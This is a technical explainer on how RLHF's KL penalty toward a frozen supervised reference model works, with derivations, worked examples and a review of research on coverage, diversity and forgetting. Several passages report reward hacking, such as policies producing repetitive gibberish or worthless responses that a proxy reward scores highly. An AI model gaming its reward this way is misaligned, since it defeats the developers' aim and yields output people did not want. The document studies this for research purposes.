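# The reference model as an anchor in RLHF: what the supervised policy's coverage is meant to protect, and whether a KL penalty protects it

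## The reference model and the KL penalty in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of what it writes. It suits tasks where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can pick the better of two. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which proposes a simpler alternative, describes the procedure as "complex and often unstable". Developers therefore usually add a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from a frozen earlier copy of itself.

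The frozen copy is called the reference model, or reference policy. It is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage in which it learns to imitate answers that people wrote. The common defence of the penalty is that the SFT model's wide range of acceptable answers is worth keeping, and that the learned predictor of human choices can be trusted only on answers like the ones the SFT model gives. The second argument is much weaker in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a related method in which a program, rather than a learned predictor, checks whether the answer is right.

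### The three stages

A summarisation project at OpenAI shows the stages clearly. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). The post is the *prompt*, x, and the summary is the *response*, y. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying these probabilities across a response gives the probability of the whole response, π(y | x). In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called a *policy*, so the language model is a policy, π.

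The team first did supervised fine-tuning. They took pretrained models, which had learned only to predict the next token in a large text corpus, and trained them further on Reddit posts that included the posters' own short summaries. This kind of imitation has known defects. The training loss doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, and it pushes the model to reproduce bad demonstrations along with good ones.

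For the second stage, hired labelers read a post with two candidate summaries and chose the better. The team collected 64,832 of these comparisons and fitted a *reward model* to them: a copy of the SFT model with an added output layer that gives one number, r(x, y). Training minimises

loss(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ],

where y_w is the summary that the labeler preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between two scores matters. If one summary scores a point higher than another, the reward model predicts that labelers will prefer it about 73% of the time; a gap of two points means about 88%.

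Reinforcement learning is the last stage. The policy generates a summary, the reward model scores it, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring summaries more likely. The main runs used a million such episodes, with the reward model held fixed.

The score r(x, y) is a *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is the quality it stands in for, which here is how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who reads only the summary. The two cannot match exactly, if only because labelers agreed with one another on just 72% of the training comparisons. Optimisation widens the gap. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised policies increasingly hard against an earlier version of their reward model, labelers at first liked the summaries more, then less, and eventually the scores ran opposite to the labelers' preferences.

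### The objective, and the penalty token by token

With the penalty included, the policy trains to maximise

E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π || π_ref).

The first term is the average proxy reward of responses that the policy itself writes. In the second, π_ref is the reference policy, β is a positive coefficient, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(π || π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ].

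The KL divergence above is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference, averaged over responses drawn from the policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. It is not a true distance, because the order of the models matters. This version, which averages over the policy's responses, is called reverse KL. Forward KL, KL(π_ref || π), averages over the reference's responses and can give a very different value.

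Nobody can sum over every possible summary, so in practice the penalty comes from samples. Each sampled response receives the modified reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ],

whose average is exactly the objective. And since the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over tokens. Lambert, in *Regularization*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, sets out the computation. The policy generates a response; the policy and the reference each process that finished text once, which yields the log-probability that each gives to every token in it; the program subtracts one from the other and adds up the differences.

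Take an invented response of four tokens, "Plane still stuck there", with these probabilities:

| Token | Policy | Reference | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| still | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| stuck | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| there | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.39 |
| Whole response | 0.108 | 0.0095 | 2.43 |

The policy is about eleven times as likely as the reference to produce this response. If the reward model scores it at 1.50, then with β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.12 and the modified reward is 1.38. With β = 0.35 the penalty is 0.85 and the modified reward is 0.65. A token that the policy has made less likely, like the third, has a negative penalty, which slightly raises the reward. The penalty for a whole response can also be negative, but the average penalty over the policy's responses cannot.

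β is the number of reward points deducted for each nat of divergence from the reference model. Small changes in β can change the divergence a lot. Stiennon and colleagues trained three 1.3-billion-parameter policies from the same SFT model against the same reward model, and the policies' final divergence from the SFT model was 3.8 nats with β = 0.10, 9.4 nats with β = 0.07 and 19.0 nats with β = 0.05. Halving β therefore multiplied the divergence by five. For comparison, sampling 512 summaries from the SFT model and keeping the one with the highest score gives a divergence of only 5.2 nats.

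A KL divergence of 19 nats is hard to call "near". It means that a typical summary from that policy (in the sense of the geometric mean) was nearly 180 million times as probable as it had been under the SFT model. Spread over about 48 tokens, this is about 0.4 nats per token, or a factor of 1.5 each time, which looks mild. At β = 0.05, the total penalty was 0.95 points, less than the score gap at which labelers would prefer the higher-scoring summary three times out of four. We can't tell from the size of β whether a policy this far from the reference still keeps the reference's range of responses.

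A fixed β also does not determine how far the policy ends up from the reference model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the direct forerunner of the summarisation project, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore set a target divergence, such as 10 nats for a task that rewarded cheerful text, and used a controller to raise β when the divergence was above the target and lower it when below, by at most 2% per update. Values of β also do not carry over well between projects, because they depend on the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model to a variance of one, while the summarisation project only shifted its scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

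The same penalty, usually with a small constant β, is still the most common restraint in RLHF as of 2026, according to Lambert, though many RLVR recipes leave it out.

### Three jobs that need not go to one model

In standard RLHF, the SFT model has three roles. Reinforcement learning starts from its weights. It generates many of the responses that labelers compare, which helps determine the kinds of text the reward model learns to judge. It is also the *anchor* from which the penalty measures the policy's departure. The mathematics does not link these roles, since π_ref appears only in the penalty. People often conflate them when they say that the penalty keeps the policy "close to the SFT model, where the reward model works".

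Developers have split the jobs in several ways. In the main runs of Ziegler and colleagues, the anchor for summaries was the pretrained GPT-2, prompted with "TL;DR:", and the anchor for stylistic tasks was GPT-2 after further training on a corpus of books. Neither had been trained on demonstrations of the task. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, tried a weighted average of the probabilities of several dialogue models as the anchor. The anchor can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. Training can also proceed without an anchor. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, shows an RLVR run that began directly from a base model, with no SFT stage and β = 0, in which the reward climbed steadily while the measured divergence rose and then fluctuated.

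Even in the summarisation project that gave the KL penalty its standard justification, the SFT model that anchored the policy supplied little of the reward model's training data. The first reward model learned from human summaries and those of a 750-million-parameter SFT model, but the policy trained against it started from a different SFT model with 1.3 billion parameters. For the final reward models, Stiennon and colleagues list the comparisons by source. Adding up their counts shows that about 77% contain no summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which fits the usual view that reward models are trained mostly on pre-RL text. But 58% contain a sample from one of the two earliest SFT models, while only about 4% contain an ordinary sample from the 1.3-billion-parameter SFT model that served as the final anchor at that size (11% if one includes high-scoring samples selected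 from many). For the 6.7-billion-parameter anchor, the share is 1%.

This may have done little harm, since all the SFT models learned from the same Reddit dataset and their summaries were probably similar. But the argument depends on that similarity. A KL penalty towards a reference model keeps the policy near the reward model's training data only to the extent that the reference model writes text like that data.

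### Where the penalty came from

The idea is older than RLHF for language models. It belongs to KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while paying for departures from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, brought it to models that generate sequences. They trained a small recurrent network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody, kept a frozen copy as the prior p, and used reinforcement learning to train a new policy q, starting from the same weights, to maximise

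E_q[r]/c − KL(q || p).

Multiplied through by c, this is the RLHF objective, with c in place of β. The reward came from hand-written rules of composition, such as staying in key and resolving leaps. The paper raises two concerns about training on reward alone: hand-made rewards are incomplete, and the output would lose diversity. Its comparison supports the first concern. A model trained only on the rules ended up choosing notes that were, on average, no more likely under the frozen copy than notes picked at random from the 38 available actions. The models with the prior kept more of what they had learned from the songs, and excessive repetition still fell from 63% of notes to almost none.

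The dialogue study took the same objective to conversation. Its reward combined signs of a user's enjoyment, such as positive sentiment, laughter and long exchanges, with a bonus for asking questions. Without the penalty, the policy asked a question at every turn and used the maximum number of tokens in every reply, much of it nonsense. Jaques and colleagues also split the penalty into two parts, and the split helps with much that follows:

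−KL(π || π_ref) = E_π[log π_ref(y | x)] + H(π).

The first part is larger when the policy produces responses that are likely under the reference. The second, H, is the policy's entropy, which is larger when the policy spreads its probability over more responses. The first part alone would favour only the reference's most likely response, while H alone would favour random strings of tokens. Without any reward, their sum is largest when the policy is an exact copy of the reference.

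Ziegler and colleagues combined this penalty with a pretrained Transformer language model and a reward model fitted to human comparisons, which makes theirs the first recognisable version of present-day RLHF. They also tested removing the penalty, using a fixed sentiment classifier as the reward instead of human comparisons. The policy produced a string of repeated words that the classifier scored as 99.97% positive. Using only an entropy bonus, which does not pull the policy towards likely text, produced different gibberish.

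The KL penalty keeps the policy close to text that is likely under the reference model, whether or not that text is good. In the same project, a coding error accidentally reversed the reward but left the penalty in place. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the policy soon produced fluent, explicit text from any prompt, however innocent.

Ziegler and colleagues gave the KL penalty several purposes. It acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid, and, in the stylistic tasks, it maintains coherence and relevance, which labelers had not been asked to judge. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues, whose labelers judged the summary as a whole, kept the first two purposes, and these became the standard explanation. In their account, the penalty encourages the policy to explore and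 deters it from collapsing to a single *mode* (one distinct kind of good response among several). It also keeps the policy from producing text too different from what the reward model was trained on.

Two reasons were given for choosing a KL penalty: it should keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, and it should preserve variety in the policy's answers. The following sections test both, because either could fail without the other. A policy might stay where the reward model is accurate but narrow to one style of answer. It might also keep all its variety around a reference model whose outputs the reward model no longer scores accurately.

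## Support, coverage and probability mass

Whether the penalty can do either job depends on which policy would exactly maximise the penalised objective. This policy, the *target distribution* π*, is the reference policy with its probabilities reweighted by an exponential function of the reward.

### Deriving the target distribution

Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. The objective is

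J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ].

If the reference gives a response zero probability, any policy that gives it positive probability has an infinite reverse KL divergence, because the ratio inside the logarithm has a zero denominator. No finite reward can offset this. The reference policy itself has zero divergence and therefore a finite J, so a policy with infinite divergence can't maximise J. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses this argument to prove that a maximiser gives positive probability only where the reference does.

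For the remaining responses, Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, gives the standard derivation. The probabilities must sum to one, so add the term λ(Σ_y π(y) − 1) to the objective, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a number chosen so that the constraint holds. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

r(y) − β ( log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] + 1 ) + λ = 0.

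Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) · exp( λ/β − 1 ).

The last factor is the same for every response, so it can only be the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Call it 1/Z. With the prompt restored, the result is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ).

A zero derivative does not by itself prove a maximum. The proof comes from replacing π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) with Z π*(y) in the objective, which turns it into

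J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*).

Only the second term depends on the policy, and it is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise. So π* is the unique best policy, and maximising the RLHF objective is the same as minimising the divergence from π*.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. Their reading separates two failures, a bad target distribution and a good one that training fails to reach. The formula for π* concerns only the first. It holds for any reward function, whether a learned reward model as in RLHF or a program that returns 0 or 1 as in RLVR.

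The effect of β is easiest to see by comparing two responses to the same prompt, since Z then cancels:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β ).

Under π*, two responses with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the reference. If one response's reward is a point higher, the ratio shifts in its favour by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1, 148 at β = 0.2 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. As β grows, π* approaches the reference, and as β shrinks towards zero, π* concentrates on the highest-scoring responses among those the reference can produce. With no penalty, an optimal policy produces only top-scoring responses. Korbak and colleagues object to this even when the reward is perfect, because people don't want a language model that writes only one thing.

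### Why intact support guarantees so little

The *support* of a policy is the set of responses to which it gives more than zero probability. If the rewards are bounded and β is above zero, exp(r/β) is a finite positive number for every response. Multiplying π_ref's probabilities by it gives zero only where π_ref is already zero, so π* has the same support as π_ref.

This result has some content. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, point out that in ordinary reinforcement learning the candidate optimal policies are usually deterministic, whereas here every one of them is random. They also prove a bound: if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response's probability changes by more than a factor of exp(1/β) in either direction. But this is a weak limit at the values of β that people use. At β = 0.05, the smallest value in the summarisation runs, it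 allows a response to become 485 million times as likely. (The scores in those runs didn't lie between 0 and 1, so the actual limit there was different.)

The result also depends on the direction of the divergence. Forward KL, KL(π_ref || π), contains no term for a response that the reference never gives. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) works through a case with two responses. The reference always gives the first, which has a reward of 0, and the second has a reward of 1. With a forward KL penalty, the best policy gives the second response with probability 1 − β, or 90% at β = 0.1. With reverse KL, it never gives the second response. However, data collected from the reference contain only the first response, so they would be the same whether the second had a reward of 1 or 0.

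For a language model, though, the set of responses with zero probability is nearly empty. The network computes a finite score, or logit, for each possible next token, and the softmax function exponentiates these scores and normalizes the results into probabilities. Because an exponential is never zero, every token has positive probability at every step, apart from rounding error, and so does every finite string of tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10²²⁵ strings of 48 tokens, and the SFT model's support includes all of them, whether they are good summaries, insults, or random characters. A guarantee that training preserves this support therefore excludes almost nothing. Zhao makes the same reservation about the theorem, noting that the probability of a whole sequence can be positive and still "astronomically small".

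The KL penalty is infinite if the policy gives a response to which the reference assigns zero probability, but it need not be very large when that probability is just above zero. A policy that always gives one particular response y has a divergence of log(1/π_ref(y)) from the reference, which grows slowly as y becomes rarer. The divergence is 6.9 nats if the reference gives y once in a thousand samples, 13.8 nats for once in a million, and 20.7 nats for once in a billion. At β = 0.05, the penalty for always giving the one-in-a-billion response is about one point of reward, so a reward model error of about that size would be enough to offset it.

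Exact zero probabilities mostly come from how people sample from a model. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both set every other token's probability to zero and rescale the rest. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a study of RLVR, uses top-p sampling at 0.95 and a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens further. It therefore defines what a model can produce by the probabilities after truncation and the rest of the sampling procedure. The KL penalty normally uses the probabilities before truncation. A trained model can thus be unable to produce a response in use even though that response had a nonzero probability when the penalty was calculated.

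### A worked example with four responses

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses. A and B are decent and equally good. C is the best, but the reward model scores it only slightly higher than A and B. D is worthless, but the reward model gives it a very high score. The SFT model almost never produces D.

| | True reward | Proxy reward | Reference | π* at β = 1 | π* at β = 0.2 | π* at β = 0.1 |
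|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.600 | 0.593 | 0.537 | 0.145 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.300 | 0.297 | 0.268 | 0.072 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.099 | 0.108 | 0.146 | 0.065 |
| D | 0 | 1.5 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.049 | 0.718 |
| KL(π* \|\| π_ref), nats | | | 0 | 0.001 | 0.16 | 4.4 |
| Entropy, nats | | | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.12 | 0.88 |

Each probability in the last column is the reference probability multiplied by exp(r/0.1), then divided by the sum of the four products. For A, the product is 0.600 × 1,097 = 658. The products for B, C and D are 329, 295 and 3,269, so the sum is 4,551.

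All four responses are in the support in every column. At β = 1 the target is almost a copy of the reference. At β = 0.2 it looks like a success on most counts, since C has gained about half as much again and D is still below 5%. At β = 0.1 the target gives D 72% of the time. The change is this abrupt because D's advantage over A is 0.8 points, which multiplies D's odds against A by 55 at β = 0.2 and by 2,981 at β = 0.1, while the reference's odds were 1 to 600. D overtakes A at about β = 0.125. (What this does to the true reward is a matter for the discussion of reward-model drift.)

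A divergence of 4.4 nats is unremarkable in real training, since two of the three summarisation policies ended further than that from their reference. Four invented responses can't show how often a real reward model has a response like D, but they show that one is possible at a moderate divergence.

The entropy row shows that monitoring entropy can miss a harmful shift in probability. At β = 0.1 the target's entropy is 0.88 nats, close to the reference's 0.90, although most of the probability has moved from decent responses to a worthless one. This is possible because entropy does not depend on which responses have the probability. Wu, Xuan and colleagues make a related point about 0/1 rewards. If the reference gives a wrong answer 90% of the time and the right one 10%, a reweighting that multiplies the right answer's odds by nine makes the two equally likely and raises the entropy from 0.33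 to 0.69 nats. If the reference is evenly split, the same reweighting raises the right answer's probability to 90% and lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0.33 nats.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula and remarks that KL-regularised RL "preserves the base policy while exponentially tilting it". In the example, the base policy is preserved only in a weak sense. A and B keep their 2:1 ratio in every column because the reward model scores them equally, but their combined share falls from 90% to 22%.

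If the four responses were single tokens, a top-p sampler set at 0.95 would never produce D from the reference, or from the target at β = 1 or β = 0.2. At β = 0.1, it would keep all four, but a sampler set at 0.9 would keep D, A and B and remove C, the best response.

### Empirical support, response coverage and mode coverage

Whether a policy can produce a response in practice depends on how many samples are drawn. A response is in a policy's *empirical support at k samples* if its probability is at least 1/k, which means that the expected number of times it appears in k samples is at least one. The chance of seeing a response with probability p at least once in k independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is about 63% when p = 1/k and k is large. In the example, the reference's empirical support at 100 samples is A, B and C. The target's empirical support at β = 0.2 also includes D, although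 the strict support has not changed.

Exact strings are too narrow a unit for measuring coverage of long text. A 48-token summary whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a total probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, so it would almost never be sampled twice. Researchers therefore group responses. Wu, Xuan and colleagues add up the probability of all correct responses to a question, and count the question as within a model's empirical support if at least one of n sampled responses passes an automated check.

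That observation depends partly on luck because it comes from a particular set of samples. After 8,192 failures in a row, the 95% upper bound on a model's success probability is still about one in 2,700, so "outside empirical support" means rare, not impossible. Checker errors also matter, because a checker that occasionally accepts a wrong answer has thousands of chances to do so.

Rarity matters during training as well as in testing. With 0/1 rewards, the basic policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, estimates each update from a batch of sampled responses, and the estimate is zero if the batch contains no correct one. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, build their measure of a model's quality on this dependence. They define *response coverage* as

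C_π = E_x [ 1 / π(Y*_x | x) ],

where Y*_x is the set of responses to prompt x that have the highest reward. The fraction inside the brackets is the expected number of samples needed to see one such response, and the expectation averages this number over prompts. A smaller value therefore means better coverage. It also limits how often best-of-N sampling (draw N responses, keep the highest-scoring one) fails to find an optimal response, since the failure rate is at most C_π/N.

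Response coverage can worsen while average success improves. If a model gives an optimal response with probability 0.5 on one prompt and 0.001 on another, its average success rate is 25% and its response coverage is (2 + 1,000)/2 = 501, nearly all due to the hard prompt. Training that changes these probabilities to 0.99 and 0.0001 nearly doubles the success rate but makes coverage ten times worse. Huang and colleagues prove that coverage can worsen in this way while reward rises, even with a KL penalty towards the base model.

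The definition also depends on which reward determines the optimal response. In RLVR, the program's check usually settles this. In RLHF, the proxy and true rewards can have different optimal responses, as in the four-response example. D is optimal under the proxy reward, so a developer who has only the reward model sees coverage improve from 1,000 under the reference to 1.4 at β = 0.1. C is optimal under the true reward, and its coverage improves from 10.1 to 6.8 as β falls to 0.2, then worsens to 15.4 at β = 0.1.

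Neither measure registers whether a policy has more than one way of being right. *Mode coverage* does. Sort the good responses to a prompt into modes, such as methods of proof or styles of answer, add up the probability of each mode, and count how many modes have at least 1/k. The count depends on how someone draws the boundaries between modes, and there is no formula for that. Here is an invented geometry problem with two valid methods of proof, under the reference and under two policies that training might produce:

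| | Algebraic proof | Geometric proof | Wrong answer | Response coverage | Modes at 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 2.9 | 2 |
| Narrowed policy | 0.9499 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 1 |
| Diluted policy | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.965 | 28.6 | 2 |

All three policies have the same support. The narrowed policy has nearly perfect response coverage, but the geometric proof is no longer in its empirical support, because a thousand samples would include one only about 10% of the time. The diluted policy keeps both methods, but producing either takes ten times as many samples as it does with the reference.

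This makes it harder to interpret *pass@k*, a common test that measures the probability that at least one of k responses succeeds. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) calls such multi-sample measures the clearest practical proxies for diverse reasoning. On the geometry problem, though, the narrowed policy beats the reference at every k. Pass@k could reveal the loss only on a problem that the algebraic method cannot solve. The paper acknowledges a different limit, that good results at large k don't prove a model has found strategies outside its base model's range.

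With 0/1 rewards, the target distribution π* is never the narrowed policy. Wu, Xuan and colleagues prove that it multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, which is at least one. The two proofs would keep their ratio of 6 to 1, and both would become more common. So for a fixed reference and direct sampling, the exact optimum in RLVR cannot worsen response coverage or expected pass@k. These researchers also report that trained models do lose solutions, but the cause must be something else, such as the path training takes. RLHF lacks this protection even at the optimum, because a learned reward model will seldom give two good proofs exactly the same score. At β = 0.05, a gap of 0.3 points in favour of algebra would change the ratio from 6 to 1 to about 2,400 to 1.

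## What the supervised model's coverage is supposed to protect

A KL penalty charges the policy for every departure from the SFT model, including departures that would improve its answers. The usual defence of that cost rests on three premises:

1. The SFT model's range contains the responses that people want.
2. Responses outside that range are mostly worse, or of unknown quality.
3. A policy that stays near the SFT model keeps that range.

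"Range" has to mean empirical support here, because strict support includes nearly every string. Premise 3 is a claim about the penalty, and the next section tests it. Premises 1 and 2 are claims about the SFT model, and how well they hold depends on what the range is supposed to supply: fluency and general competence, diversity, calibrated uncertainty, or habits learned from demonstrations. (People also value the range as the region where the reward model is reliable, which is a separate question.)

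Premise 2 is true of an average string, since almost everything the SFT model never writes is gibberish. But reinforcement learning favors strings that score well, and their quality depends on the reward. In RLVR, a correct answer is correct however rarely the SFT model would have given it. In RLHF, a rare response with a high score might be a real improvement or a mistake by the reward model, so the "of unknown quality" half of the premise is easier to defend.

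There is also good evidence that typical SFT responses are not the best available. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model about 73% of the time.

### Why a perfect reward would not be enough

Korbak and colleagues argue that training on reward alone would ruin the language model even if the reward model made no mistakes. The unpenalised optimum contains only top-scoring responses, so a policy that maximises a perfect measure of haiku quality writes the same haiku every time. If several haiku tie for first place, the policy can write any mixture of them, including just one.

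Better exploration would not help, because the optimum is the same even if training samples uniformly from all possible strings. The problem arises because the reward scores each response separately, so a haiku gets the same score even if the policy has already written it a thousand times.

Korbak and colleagues see two reasons to keep a full distribution even for translation or summarisation, where they grant there is a case that people need only the best response. First, the distribution carries information about the model's uncertainty. Second, a language model's single most probable output is often poor, and methods that use the whole distribution do better, such as sampling many chains of reasoning and taking the most common final answer.

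The KL penalty replaces the one-response optimum with π*, which Korbak and colleagues read as a Bayesian posterior with the reference as its prior. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) explain that, on this reading, training with no penalty (β = 0) treats the reward as absolute truth, while a strong penalty makes the update modest. They also suggest making the correspondence with probability explicit by asking people how likely a response is to have some desired property and using the logarithm of their estimate as the reward. If r(x, y) = β log P(good | x, y), then exp(r/β) is P(good | x, y), and π* is the reference model conditioned on the response being good. An ordinary reward model doesn't estimate this probability, because it learns only which of two responses people prefer.

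The SFT model is also an odd choice of prior. Its probabilities reflect how often demonstrators write something, not how likely it is to be good. If one phrasing is ten times as common as another and the two score equally, it is still ten times as likely under π*. That is right if the goal is to reproduce human writing habits, but it has no justification as a judgment of quality.

Korbak and colleagues argue that the divergence term matters more than the reinforcement learning. They say that reinforcement learning degenerates without a KL term, while Generative Distributional Control, which minimises the forward KL divergence from a target distribution without maximising a reward, works about as well as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

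The claim about unpenalised training looks weaker now than it did in 2022. Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* lists recent recipes for tool-using agents that have dropped the penalty. GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up learning, and the recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 have no reference policy. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his collaborators found that a small penalty made training collapse less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on β = 0.

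These successes are consistent with the mathematics, because a training run can stop long before it reaches the optimum, and a checker that gives every correct answer a score of 1 creates no preference among correct answers. They also show that an unpenalised run can produce a useful model, at least when the reward is hard to exploit.

### Fluency and general competence

Fluency is the easiest thing to protect in RLHF. Without the anchor, the early experiments described above produced repetitive nonsense that scored well. General competence, meaning skill at tasks the reward doesn't measure, is harder to protect, and InstructGPT is the best-known example of this difficulty.

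Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and rank responses, and used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. They included a per-token KL penalty towards the SFT model in each PPO run to limit overoptimisation. The trained models still did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP and a French-to-English translation test. The team called this loss an "alignment tax".

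To reduce it, they added this term to the penalised objective:

γ E_{z∼pretraining}[ log π(z) ].

The new term raises the probability of text z from the pretraining corpus, and γ sets its weight. It reduced the declines in performance on every benchmark without much change in labelers' preferences. The models scored above GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, but still scored below it on DROP, SQuAD and translation.

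Ouyang and colleagues also tried the simpler remedy of raising β. This significantly lowered the reward on held-out prompts and never fully restored performance on DROP and SQuAD. They did find a value of γ that reversed the losses on both tests while reducing reward only slightly. Using GPT-3 as the anchor instead of the SFT model gave results similar to raising β.

GPT-3 had the missing skills, so that last result can't be due only to an anchor that lacked them. A more likely explanation is that the penalty compares the two models on the policy's own responses to the training prompts, which came from customers. Customers mostly asked for generated text and brainstorming, so the policy could get worse at reading-comprehension questions without incurring much penalty.

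The pretraining term covers a much wider range of text. It also uses the opposite direction of KL divergence, because maximising the average of log π(z) over a corpus is the same as minimising the forward divergence KL(p_corpus || π), which grows when the policy gives too little probability to text in the corpus. The experiment doesn't show whether the wider text or the different direction contributed more to the result.

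More recent research on forgetting makes divergence look like a more useful guide. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) studied how models lose earlier skills while learning a new task. According to Lambert, the amount of forgetting closely tracked KL(π₀ || π), where π₀ is the model before training and the average is over the new task's prompts. A curve fitted to this quantity alone explained 96% of the variance in forgetting. The results concern performance on new tasks, not a learned model of human preferences.

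At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT because it used on-policy data, meaning responses the model generates during its own training. Many policies can solve a new task, and a model that learns from its own responses tends to end at one close to where it started. Some of the preservation people credit to the KL penalty may therefore come from on-policy sampling, which happens with or without a penalty.

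However, the correlation doesn't show that a stronger penalty would prevent forgetting. It involves forward KL, while the usual penalty is reverse KL, KL(π || π_ref). InstructGPT also reports a case where a larger penalty failed to restore old skills.

The finding is also a problem for premise 1, because the anchor is itself a product of SFT. Lambert cites an experiment in which models learned to navigate from visual input using absolute directions, such as north and east, and were then tested with relative directions, such as left and right. The original model scored 80.8%. Reinforcement learning raised this to 91.8%, but SFT reduced it to 1.3%. Keeping a later policy near the SFT model will not restore a skill that SFT has already destroyed.

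### Diversity

Researchers can directly measure whether the SFT model has more variety than the RLHF model. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) did so for summarisation and for general instructions in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. For summarisation, they trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the Reddit posts and comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had used. For instructions, they used existing models from the AlpacaFarm research project.

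They sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and measured diversity in three ways. The first counts distinct sequences of up to five words or tokens, with a correction for length. The second converts each response into a vector that represents its meaning and takes one minus the average similarity between vectors. The third uses a separate model to estimate how often sentences from different responses contradict each other and how often one implies another.

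RLHF made responses to the same prompt substantially less varied than they had been after SFT. On some measures, even responses to different prompts became more alike. This happened despite a KL penalty with β = 0.05, which Kirk and colleagues had chosen to balance performance against overoptimisation. In summarisation, then, the SFT model had variety worth protecting, and a standard KL penalty failed to protect much of it.

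Diversity isn't always lost. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity on instruction following. One possible reason is that the AlpacaFarm SFT model was trained on the outputs of another language model, text-davinci-003, and so may have had less variety to lose than a model trained on many people's writing.

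The same experiments count against premise 2. RLHF models outperformed SFT models on unfamiliar inputs, such as news articles after training on Reddit posts, and their advantage grew as the test inputs became less like the training data. GPT-4 judged the responses in place of people. Moving away from the SFT model reduced variety but improved quality. Whether that is a good trade may depend on the task, since someone who wants fifty story ideas needs more variety than someone who needs one summary.

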